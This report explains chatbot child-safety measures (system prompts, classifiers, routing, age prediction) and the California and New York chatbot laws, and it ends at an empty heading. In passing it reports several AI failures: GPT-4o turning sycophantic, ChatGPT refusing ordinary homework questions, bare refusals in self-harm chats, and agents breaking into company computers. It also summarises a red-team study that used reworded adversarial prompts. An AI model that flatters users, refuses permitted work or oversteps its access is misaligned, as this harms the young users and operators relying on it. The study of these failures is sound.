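# Chatbot child-safety measures outside the model: what prompts, filters, age checks and parental controls can do without retraining

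## The chatbot model and the system around it

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The chatbots that teenagers use for homework, entertainment and personal advice, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on a language model, a neural network that has learned from enormous quantities of text and writes the replies. Around the model, the company adds written instructions, programs that check messages for signs of danger, account settings, and rules about which users get which version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

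A company can try to protect children by changing the model or the system around it, and people disagree about which is necessary. Some think prompts, filters, age checks and parental controls can be enough without retraining. Others think the model itself must be trained to treat minors differently. A third group would keep minors off some chatbots altogether, whatever their safeguards. This disagreement matters because laws now impose child-safety duties on operators, the businesses that make chatbots available to users, and many operators cannot retrain the model they use.

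### From message to reply

A chatbot product can move a likely minor into a teen version without involving the language model that answers their questions. When a fifteen-year-old types a question, the product looks up their account before any text reaches the model. The account holds a stated date of birth, perhaps a link to a parent's account, and in some products an estimate of the user's age. ChatGPT bases its estimate on signals such as the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use the product and how long the account has existed, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If an account looks like a minor's, ChatGPT moves it into the teen version, even if its owner gave an adult's birth date at sign-up.

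Next the product assembles the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, which is text from the operator that instructs the model. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, includes guidance on sensitive conversations in its system prompt. Then come the earlier messages in the conversation, followed by the new one. The model keeps no memory of its own between replies, so the product sends the history again every time. The input has a length limit. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, when a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the limit, the product cuts it down, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not notice. If a child mentions being fourteen near the start of a very long chat, the model may therefore no longer have that information two hours later, unless the product has stored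 the age elsewhere.

Instructions in the input can conflict, as when the system prompt forbids romantic roleplay and the user asks for it. OpenAI ranks instructions by where they come from: fixed rules at the top, then system messages from OpenAI, then messages from the business that built the application, then the user's own. One reason OpenAI gives for having the system level is that some rules may need to vary with the user's age. Training gives the model a tendency to follow this ranking but doesn't guarantee that it will, so a prompt is only about as reliable as that tendency.

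The model then writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates each token from the input and its weights, which are numbers set during training. The weights do not change during the conversation, though the developer may use the conversation for later training if the user's settings allow it.

Classifiers are separate programs that run alongside the chatbot model and sort messages, replies or whole accounts into categories such as "self-harm" or "likely under 18". Some classifiers, called guard models, are language models that apply a written policy. Anthropic runs a small classifier on active conversations on its website, and when it detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner appears with ways to reach a helpline. Because the banner comes from this separate system rather than from Claude, as Anthropic tells its users, it can appear beside a good reply or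 a bad one.

An output filter can block or replace a reply before the user sees it. The product can also route the conversation to another model, a fixed response or a human service. By October 2025, ChatGPT had a router that moved conversations with signs of acute distress to models that OpenAI thought would handle them better, according to the company's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). Finally, the interface shows the reply, perhaps with a reminder to take a break, and normally hides the system prompt.

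### When a classifier gets it wrong

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the system acts. Lowering the threshold means the classifier misses fewer harmful cases (false negatives) but flags more harmless ones (false positives). Raising it does the reverse.

When a classifier looks for something rare, most of its flags can be false alarms even if it seems accurate. Suppose that 1,000 of a million messages show a real risk of self-harm, and that a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 messages correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so more than nine in ten flags would be mistakes. That may be tolerable if a flag only brings up a helpline banner, but probably not if it sends a message to a parent.

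Adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for teenagers get a notice and can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document, but teenagers it mistakes for adults have little reason to complain. OpenAI has chosen to apply the under-18 version when it is unsure of someone's age, accepting that more adults will be treated as teenagers.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) tested a single ChatGPT account set up as a child's. Another chatbot wrote opening prompts in seven risk areas, and software reworded each prompt until it drew an unsuitable answer or 15 rewordings had failed. People then typed the resulting prompts into the child account. ChatGPT made both kinds of error. It refused some plainly educational questions, such as ones about anatomy homework or how to avoid being hacked, and it let through some health advice unfit for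 minors and some borderline sexual content. Because the prompts were synthetic and reworded to provoke failures, the results show what sort of mistakes occur but give little indication of how often an ordinary teenager would meet them.

The same team repeated the exercise with two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and more unsuitable material got through. This suggests that much of the protection comes from the model, even on an account with parental controls. But the researchers were working from outside the product, so they could not check whether its other safety layers were the same each time.

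### Where the weights come from

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units, and a weight is a number that sets the strength of a connection between two of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models, the larger of which has about 117 billion weights. In pre-training, the network predicts what comes next in a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. For leading models this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours of chip time, or about 240 years on a single chip.

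Pre-training gives a base model broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving, which post-training supplies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's post-training procedure. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of ideal responses. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them on correctness, safety and whether users like them, and an algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. The mix of signals shapes how the final model behaves.

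A chatbot uses broadly the same weights for chemistry homework, flirtation and conversations about grief, with users of every age, so an engineer can't identify and edit a separate group of weights that controls how it talks to a fourteen-year-old. To change the model's behaviour, the engineer has to train it and then check what else has changed.

### Why retraining is slower and less selective

An episode from April 2025 shows the difference in speed between changing a chatbot's system and retraining its model. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that the model had become markedly sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to soften the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neither step involved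 any training. By contrast, OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in roughly a year, each with new post-training followed by automated tests, expert trials and a trial on a small share of users.

Computing need not be what slows retraining. Researchers have fine-tuned very capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Much of the delay comes from testing whether the retrained model is safe to release, and OpenAI's tests had missed the sycophancy.

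Selectivity is the more interesting problem, because training meant for one setting can change a model's behaviour in others. The best-documented case is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality for users who chose it, and the reward for that personality happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. The company applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that prompt. By the time OpenAI had traced the cause, its next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training, and it came out with the same habit. For its coding product, OpenAI added a line to the prompt telling the model not to mention goblins, which suppressed the habit without removing it from the weights. The company also published a command for users who wanted to remove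 that line and have the goblins back.

A rule for minors would have the same structure as the Nerdy reward, since both call for a behavior only when a certain signal is present, so spillover is a worry for anyone who trains on an age signal. The Nerdy case also shows that conditional training mostly works. Nerdy conversations made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so these mentions were nearly 80 times as common per response there as elsewhere. The wording of the Nerdy prompt itself caused some of that gap.

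Fine-tuning can also have serious side effects. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models to sound warmer and found that their error rates on safety-critical tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. A reply, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), suggests that the fine-tuning text may have caused the damage rather than the warm tone, and calls for a comparison model trained on the same text without the tone. That would change what a developer should do about the problem, but on either account training for warmth made the models less reliable. A more extreme side effect is emergent misalignment, the subject of *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), in which fine-tuning on a narrow task produces bad behaviour across subjects far outside the training data.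 Why narrow data has such wide effects remains an open question.

Prompts and filters also have side effects, such as refusals to help with anatomy homework. But an operator can apply a prompt to teen accounts alone and remove it the same day.

### Sorting a measure into one layer or the other

A measure belongs to the system layer if it leaves the weights of the model that converses with the user unchanged, and is a model-level change if it alters them. Most measures are easy to classify. For example, a new system prompt, a stricter filter and a parental time limit all belong to the system layer.

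A self-harm classifier is itself a trained network, and building one may take a lot of data and work. It still counts as part of the system layer because training it doesn't change the chatbot model's weights.

Moving teenagers to a different model that already exists is also a system-layer change, even though the replies may change completely. ChatGPT's router for distressed users switched users between existing models in this way, and so did the return to the older GPT-4o. If a laboratory fine-tunes a model for teenagers and then sends them to it, only the routing is a system-layer change, because the fine-tuning changes the model itself.

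A model trained to behave differently when it receives an "under 18" signal depends on both its training and the system around it. The signal comes from the account, through a stated birth date or an age prediction, while the model's weights determine the response. A well-trained model won't adjust its behaviour for a child whose account is marked as an adult's, and a perfect age check achieves little if the signal doesn't change the model's behaviour. OpenAI's under-18 principles, announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), also depend on both parts, since they set out intended model behaviour and rely on the product to identify the teenagers.

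A published rule does not by itself show that a model's weights have changed. Training may lag behind the written rules, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Outsiders often cannot tell which protections come from the model and which from the system around it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) credits both model protections and product interventions for the current teen product, but does not specify what each does. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by testing Claude's handling of suicide and self-harm without the system prompt, which shows more clearly what the weights contribute.

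### Who can change what

A lab that runs its own chatbot, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, can change every part of the system because it trains the model, writes the system prompt, sets the filter thresholds and holds the account data.

A business that rents a model through a programming interface sends text to the laboratory's computers and gets text back. It can write its own instructions, which rank below the laboratory's, and run its own classifiers on the inputs and outputs. The laboratory may add system messages that the business never sees. The business cannot change the model's weights unless the laboratory sells fine-tuning as a service. Only the business can supply the user's age, because the model OpenAI provides this way cannot tell whether a separate end user exists, let alone how old that user is.

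Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and whoever runs one can change everything, including the weights. The model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it unless someone fine-tunes them away, but the developer's filters, age checks and monitoring don't come with the download. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it warned that some businesses would have to rebuild such protections themselves. It also noted that it could not add safeguards or revoke access afterwards. The smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, so its operator could be a large company or a teenager with a decent laptop.

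## What child-safety laws require of chatbot operators

California and New York impose their chatbot duties on the operator, whether it trains its own model or rents or downloads one. A small company with no access to the weights therefore has nearly the same duties to a fifteen-year-old user as OpenAI does. Whether it can comply depends on how each duty is worded.

ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported that Congress had done little to regulate AI, so the detailed rules for American operators come from the states. Twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection non-profit, told LaCasse that the newest laws in California and New York were the most comprehensive so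 far.

### California's SB 243

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines companion chatbots as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Because this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how it is advertised, Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose assistants as well as apps sold as companions. The law excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can only discuss the game, and simple voice-operated speakers.

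Some of the duties protect users of every age. The operator must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It also may not let the chatbot talk to anyone unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express thoughts of either to a crisis line. From July 2027, the operator must report each year how many referrals it made.

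When the operator knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 adds three duties. The operator must tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. The last duty covers only explicit images and replies that directly tell a minor to engage in sexual conduct, so a written erotic roleplay could fall outside it.

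An operator can meet all of these requirements without changing the model's weights. The notices and the timer are features of the interface, a self-harm classifier can trigger the referral, and a filter can check images before they appear. The weak point of SB 243 is that its protections for minors apply only to users the operator knows are minors, so an operator that never checks ages has to apply them to few users.

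### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), replaces SB 243's three duties towards known minors with a much longer list. Its wording appears to remove the old duties on 1 January 2027 but start most of the new ones on 1 July. For those six months, California's chatbot statutes would contain neither the old break reminder nor the new time limits. The general AI notice and the crisis protocol stay in force throughout.

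Under Adam's Law, an operator cannot avoid child-safety duties by not knowing its users' ages. It must either determine every user's age, chiefly from a signal that the device's operating system or app store sends, or give the child protections to everyone. Colorado's 2026 law also requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. Eichen and Leong read Colorado's draft regulations as accepting largely the same techniques. In California, an operator that identifies children and keeps them out must still publish a description of how it checks ages, but it is exempt from almost all other requirements, including risk assessments, audits and parental controls.

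Operators that allow children to use their chatbots must start them on default settings that only a parent can change. These settings limit each session to one hour and total daily use across all of the operator's companion chatbots to two hours. They also turn off push notifications and memory between conversations. The defaults stay in place if no parent has linked an account. Parents can also block a child under 16 from using the chatbots.

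As an exception to the memory rule, an operator may give users aged 16 and 17 memory by default if it has effective controls to keep memory from weakening the chatbot's safeguards. The statute's examples include stopping memory from reviving risky topics and limiting conversation length. These are the closest Adam's Law comes to naming a technique for controlling a chatbot's replies, and both belong to the system layer. The law's definition of memory also excludes information necessary for a child's safety, so an operator could presumably keep a note that a user is fourteen while discarding everything else they said.

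The crisis protocol requires more than SB 243's referral. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a linked parent, if this does not endanger the child, or connect the child directly to a helpline. If it learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years.

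The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from doing fourteen listed things with a child. Some are obvious, such as encouraging self-harm, drinking or disordered eating. Others concern the relationship a chatbot seems to offer: expressing romantic interest, claiming to be sentient, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, and "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The list also includes trying to diagnose the child, suggesting that the child needs to come back often, and advising the child on how to hide chatbot use from parents.

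The remaining duties concern data. An operator may not sell a child's personal information or use what the child tells the chatbot to target advertising. It may use or share the information only as far as necessary to provide the service the child requested, keep users safe, comply with the law, or defend legal claims.

### New York's S9051B

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The signed text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), prohibits operators from providing twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" to minors. The law covers any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses, even if it does not resemble a companion. Research and technical tools are exempt only if they cannot respond on other subjects, so a general assistant that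 could discuss a student's loneliness is covered even if the student uses it only for history essays.

Several of the twelve bans overlap with California's list, but others go further. A chatbot may not present anything to a minor as its personal opinion, even when asked. It may not imply that it is an authority figure or has a professional relationship with the user, and it may not ask unsolicited questions about the user's emotions. Read literally, these bans cover ordinary homework help. "I think your second draft is stronger" looks like a personal opinion, and a chatbot that introduces itself as a student's tutor implies a professional relationship. Gluck told ABC News that several categories are broad or undefined, which leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can issue rules that may clarify some of this,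 and those rules can also add other features that simulate companionship to the list.

Another rule bars the chatbot from using health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The operator can enforce this at the system layer by leaving the old messages out of the model's input. Telling personal messages from the rest is harder, so a cautious operator might drop everything older than twelve hours.

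The bill changed considerably before the governor signed it. As printed in January, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would have barred chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me", a rule that a simple word filter could have done much to enforce. It prohibited flattery only when the chatbot put it above the user's safety, whereas the signed law has no such limit. The January version also let injured people sue a chatbot's developer as well as its operator. Lawmakers dropped both private suits and the separate category of developer, so the attorney general enforces the law, and a company that only trains a model for others to offer is no longer clearly subject to it.

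Operators must also check ages before they provide any of the twelve features. They can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. The law firm Fox Rothschild contrasts this requirement with most state chatbot laws, which protect minors only where the operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18. New York's earlier crisis rule, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, remains in force alongside the new law. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service.

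The table sorts the main duties in the three laws by what they regulate.

| Duty | SB 243 | Adam's Law | S9051B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Features and notices** | | | |
| Age determination | None; extra duties for known minors | Every user, or child protections for all | Before any of the twelve features |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | Where a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors until 2027 | Repeated during long conversations, in language for children | No separate notice |
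| Breaks and time limits | Reminder every three hours until 2027 | One hour per session and two per day by default | None |
| Memory | None | Off by default, with an exception at 16 and 17 | No personal information over twelve hours old or from earlier sessions |
| Crisis referral | Protocol for all users | Also a parental alert or direct helpline connection in imminent danger | Left to New York's existing law |
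| **Limits on what the chatbot says** | | | |
| Encouraging self-harm | Protocol to prevent such content | Reasonable measures | Ban |
| Sexual content | Reasonable measures, for images and direct urging, until 2027 | Reasonable measures | Ban |
| Romance and relationships | None | Reasonable measures against romantic interest or claims of special understanding | Ban on implying any personal or professional relationship |
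| Claims to be human or have emotions | AI notice only | Reasonable measures | Ban |
| Flattery | None | Reasonable measures, if excessive | Ban |
| Emotional reliance | None | Reasonable measures | Ban on emotional appeals and unsolicited emotional questions |
| Discouraging outside help | None | Reasonable measures | Ban |
| **Limits on data** | | | |
| Advertising and sale | None | No sale, and no targeting from conversations | None |
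| Other uses | None | Only as needed for the service, safety or legal purposes | Data from age checks only for that purpose, then deletion |

### "Reasonable measures" and outright bans

The two states' limits on speech set different tests, though they look similar. California's "reasonable measures" is a standard of effort, so an operator breaks the law by doing too little, and one bad reply does not by itself prove a violation. If a chatbot tells a thirteen-year-old that it loves her, the legal question is what the operator had done to prevent it. Adam's Law does not define "reasonable measures" or name a technique. Possible measures include a system prompt that forbids romance, a classifier that checks replies for it, and fine-tuning that makes the model less likely to write it.

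A separate clause requires the operator to take and document measures that reasonably mitigate each child-safety risk in its own risk assessment, so the cheapest measure may not be enough. Suppose the operator's tests show that the chatbot follows the prompt for twenty messages and then starts to flirt. The operator would then struggle to defend the prompt alone as reasonable. It could add an output filter, shorten conversations, switch to another model, fine-tune the current one or exclude children. Of these, only fine-tuning would change the weights of the chatbot's model. On this reading, Adam's Law would force an operator to retrain only if every other measure fell short, no better model was available and the operator still wanted to serve children.

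What counts as reasonable may also depend on who the operator is. A laboratory that trains its own model can retrain it, which a business renting a model may be unable to do, so a court might expect more of the laboratory. Against this, one could argue that the business could have chosen a safer supplier. The statute doesn't settle this, so courts will probably have to. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue over breaches of the crisis, default-setting, notice and speech duties.

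New York's bans make no exception for operators that take reasonable measures. Suppose an operator's model would write a million flattering replies a year to minors in New York without safeguards, and the safeguards stop 99.9% of them. Those safeguards might well satisfy a law that requires only reasonable measures, but the chatbot would still send 1,000 flattering replies. If each were a separate violation, the maximum penalty of $25,000 each would total $25 million.

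The statute prohibits "design features" that generate the listed outputs, so an operator could argue that a stray compliment is a failure of its design rather than a feature of it. But the definition covers features that produce such outputs "at any point" in an interaction, which suggests that one compliment may be enough. Sycophancy makes the argument even harder, because it can come out of training without anyone designing it, as it did with GPT-4o. How the attorney general and the courts interpret "design features" will matter more to operators than how many outputs the statute lists.

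Fine-tuning changes the model that produces the replies, but it only makes some replies less likely, so a retrained model would still produce a few that violate a ban on outcomes. Operators can avoid this risk almost entirely by keeping minors out or by offering a tool narrow enough to be exempt. For other operators, the strictness of S9051B is a reason to combine retraining with measures outside the model, and the text contains no preference for either.

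A New York court can order an operator to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, including a model's weights.

### What risk assessments and audits examine

From 1 July 2027, a California operator that admits children must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment covers the chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation" with child users, which would include prompts and filter settings as well as the model. It must address physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination.

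For each kind of harm, the operator summarises the results of any tests it ran, describes its method, cites the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and lists any child-safety experts who helped it develop new tests. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must justify doing no other testing. This rule matters because a benchmark may consist of isolated questions, while some behaviour on California's list, such as encouraging emotional reliance, could take weeks to develop. A business that rents its model can do all of this by testing the finished product, since the statute does not require access to weights or training data.

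The definition of "substantial modification" is also based on the finished product, covering a new version, release or other update that "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. A retrained model would usually qualify, but so might a rewritten system prompt, a looser filter or a switch to another existing model. If a business rents its model and the supplier's update materially changes the chatbot's behaviour, the business is supposed to have assessed the new version before anyone used it. It will therefore need advance warning of updates or the right to stay on the old version.

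To that extent, Adam's Law reduces the speed advantage of the system layer. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI eased the problem within hours by changing the system prompt. Under Adam's Law, someone could argue that such a prompt materially changed the chatbot and needed its own risk assessment first. OpenAI could reply that restoring a chatbot's earlier behaviour isn't the kind of change legislators had in mind. That argument would be reasonable, but the statute has no exception for urgent repairs.

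The audit requirement starts later and applies to fewer operators. An operator must have its first independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's public release if that is later, and another every two years. It also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification that its own assessment shows to be riskier for children. Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt. Many businesses that rent or download their models will qualify for this exemption, but they must still do the risk assessment. The statute contains two versions of the audit rules, and which one applies depends on the outcome of another bill, AB 1405. Both versions have the same timetable and exemption.

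The auditor reports on whether the operator set up suitable policies and followed them, what it did about the risks it found, and how it tested whether those measures worked. Operators must hand over the documents reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor doesn't have to run new tests on the chatbot, so the audit is mainly a check on the operator's records and internal controls. The attorney general receives a summary and can request the full report for cause. The public gets only a high-level summary, which may not be enough to distinguish the two layers' protections.

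### What the states suing OpenAI want

Other states have gone to court under laws written long before chatbots. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and many identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They also accuse it of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to build dependence, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

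Because these are consumer-protection cases, OpenAI could address some of the complaints without changing ChatGPT. For example, the states object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. A higher rating would give parents different information without changing the model or the system layer.

The states seek remedies that go well beyond OpenAI's advertising. According to *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026), they want court orders that change how ChatGPT works, civil penalties, damages, the deletion of data, and a conditional bar on developing AI models that can improve themselves. An order to change ChatGPT could concern the account system or what the chatbot says. OpenAI could add age checks or a session limit in the account system, but if a court ordered it to stop ChatGPT from coaching teenagers in self-harm, it would have to find a method that worked, much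 as operators must under New York's law.

Penalties and damages would not directly require changes to the model or the system around it, though large ones might persuade OpenAI to change both. OpenAI could delete stored conversations without changing the model, unless a court extended the order to models trained on them. The ban on self-improving models concerns how OpenAI develops future systems, and it relates more to the states' complaints about AI agents that broke into other companies' computers than to their complaints about children.

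OpenAI also cites measures at both layers in its defence. In a statement in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company pointed to "parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections". The first two belong to the system layer, but the company again did not specify what the model protections were.

Other states sued both before and after these eight. Florida sued in June and asked for, among other things, an order against collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI could comply with such an order through its accounts and data handling. Oregon sued over child safety in November, according to Campbell's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (2026). California's attorney general sued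 the same month. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the complaint is partly about the models themselves, accusing OpenAI of developing models that could put the public at risk.

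## The case for safeguards outside the model: prompts, classifiers and routing

Most language models can talk to a child more suitably if they are told that the user is a child. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports results from KORA, an open-source benchmark in which one AI plays a child and another grades the conversation. Each model was tested twice, once with its default settings and once with an instruction giving the child's age. All 32 models scored better with the instruction, by 26 points on average, without any change to their weights.

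People who think safeguards outside the model can be enough argue from results like this one. On their view, an operator needs to supply the user's age, write good instructions and catch the replies that still go wrong. It can change any of these safeguards within hours and apply them only to teenagers' accounts. It can test a filter separately on a fixed set of labelled messages, whereas a retrained model needs testing on everything it does. A business that rents its model often has no other option. The argument still depends on training, but assumes that somebody else has already done it well enough.

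Suppose a fifteen-year-old asks a chatbot for a plan to lose ten kilos in three weeks. A good reply would leave out the plan, explain why crash dieting is dangerous at her age, and suggest talking to a doctor or parent. Another fifteen-year-old, who swims competitively, asks how much she should eat on training days. She needs a useful answer, so a good safeguard wouldn't block both questions.

### Telling the model that its user is a teenager

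The easiest measure to implement is a separate system prompt for minors' accounts. For the diet request, it might tell the model not to give calorie limits, fasting schedules or target weights, but to answer ordinary questions about food and sport as usual.

If the girl who wants the diet replies that she is really 25, the ranking of instructions matters. OpenAI lets users and businesses override its defaults but not its hard rules, which include its under-18 principles. Under those principles, the model should take extra care with body image and disordered eating. If the model follows the ranking, her claim won't override those principles.

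Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, measured how much chatbots' replies improve when the model is told a child's age. They wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask and put them to 13 models in three ways: with no sign that a child was asking, with a hint such as a mention of a school friend, and with a system instruction giving the age range. An AI judge scored the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as safety, suitable language and emotional support. The hint raised the average score by 0.89 points and the instruction by 1.67. With the instruction, every model averaged above 3.8 and the best reached 4.98.

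Some of this gain comes from the test's design. The judge assessed every reply as one meant for a young child, so a model with no sign that the user was a child lost points for writing as if to an adult. This also happens in real products, where the account may show an age that the model can't infer from the question. The larger weakness is that nobody has calibrated the judge's scores against human experts' scores. The children in the test were also younger than the girl with the diet plan.

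An older experiment shows how much the wording of a prompt matters. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) tested six models, all since overtaken by newer ones, on 299 risky questions that a child might innocently ask. It used four system prompts. The first described the chatbot as a teaching assistant for children, and the second as a maths tutor for 12-year-olds. The third added an instruction not to answer anything irrelevant, and the fourth added a further reminder to keep answers safe and appropriate for a 12-year-old. The table shows how often each model refused.

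| Model | Assistant for children | Maths tutor, age 12 | Tutor told to ignore irrelevant questions | The same, plus safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.3% | 56.2% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.4% | 28.8% | 76.6% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.7% | 70.6% | 96.3% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.4% | 65.9% | 87.3% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.4% | 31.4% | 92.6% | 71.6% |
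| R1 distilled | 6.4% | 17.1% | 22.4% | 19.1% |

Mentioning children in the prompt had very little effect. The prompt with the highest refusal rates told the model to stay on topic, which isn't a safety instruction as such. That instruction suits a maths tutor, although the tutor would turn away the swimmer as well as the dieter. It is hard to see what would count as "irrelevant" for a general assistant. R1 distilled never refused more than 22.4% of the questions, so a prompt that works on one model can fail on another.

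Oddly, the safety reminder lowered refusals in all six models. However, MinorBench counts any substantial answer as unsafe. One of its examples of a risky question comes from a child whose friend has used the word "sissy", and a kind, sensible answer would count against the model as much as a cruel one. If a child asks what to do about feeling sad, "I can't answer that question. Please talk to a therapist" counts as a success. The reminder may have led the models to give more good answers, more bad ones or both, and refusal rates can't show which.

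Arif and colleagues count a bare refusal as a failure, which seems a better test. When nothing in the question suggested a child, 25% of replies refused without offering any guidance. The figure was 84% in the self-harm category, where such a refusal may do the most damage.

An age prompt also helps more with some risks than with others. In KORA's tests, it raised scores by 27 points for physical and legal safety and for online safety, but by only 14 points for psychological and emotional safety, where the models had scored poorly without it. The diet request involves both physical and psychological risks, since the plan is physically dangerous and the wish for it may come from distress.

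Finally, the operator has to write a rule that uses the age. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) describes 1,050 experiments with commercial chatbots. The chatbots identified a child's age 93 to 99% of the time when the user stated it, but none of them then blocked the child, contrary to the companies' own privacy policies. The products lacked a fairly simple rule for acting on the age.

### Checking the question and the reply

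A model can fail to follow a rule in its prompt, but a classifier lets the operator enforce the rule anyway. When the girl sends her request, an input classifier scores it for signs of disordered eating. If the score is 0.7 and the operator's threshold is 0.8 for adults and 0.5 for teenagers, her message triggers a response, but an identical message from an adult does not. The response could be as mild as adding a line of instructions to the model. An output classifier scores the model's draft reply in the same way.

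The output check is more useful for avoiding false alarms. The swimmer's question mentions calories and body weight, so it might score nearly as high as the diet request. A reply about eating enough before training should score much lower than a starvation plan. The output check takes time, so the product must either hold back the reply until the check is finished or show it and perhaps withdraw it.

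General-purpose filters work badly for young people. For *YouthSafe*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected real chats from 15 people aged 13 to 21 and added synthetic conversations, for a total of 12,449 short exchanges. They labelled these for risks ranging from sexual content to manipulation and emotional overreliance. On 2,921 test exchanges, OpenAI's Moderation API, a widely available filter, caught fewer than 5% of the risky ones, though 91% of its flags were correct. The filter is designed to detect overt harms such as hate and explicit sex, and most of the risks in this test were subtler. YouthSafe, a guard model which the researchers fine-tuned on their data, caught 89% of the risky exchanges, and 88% of its flags were correct.

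Those figures somewhat overstate how well YouthSafe would work in real chats. Its test exchanges came from the same collection as its training data, and 63% of them were risky, compared with 23% of the exchanges in the real chats. Its published scores imply that it flagged about 21% of the harmless exchanges. If its error rates were the same in the real chats, only about 56% of its flags would be correct. That estimate may be too low, because some of the harmless test exchanges came from conversations written to illustrate a risk and may have been unusually hard to classify. Still, an operator that blocked every flagged reply would probably block many good ones.

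Many harmful replies contain nothing a simple filter could catch. *SaplingGuard* (2026), which proposes a guardrail for adolescents, grades replies on a five-point scale. A reply gets −1 if it gives no harmful instructions but makes a harmful idea seem normal, for instance through excessive empathy or by playing down the risk. If a chatbot told the girl it understood how much she wanted to lose weight fast, and then chatted about how other people do it, its reply would get −1 even if it included no calorie figures.

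### Rewriting instead of blocking

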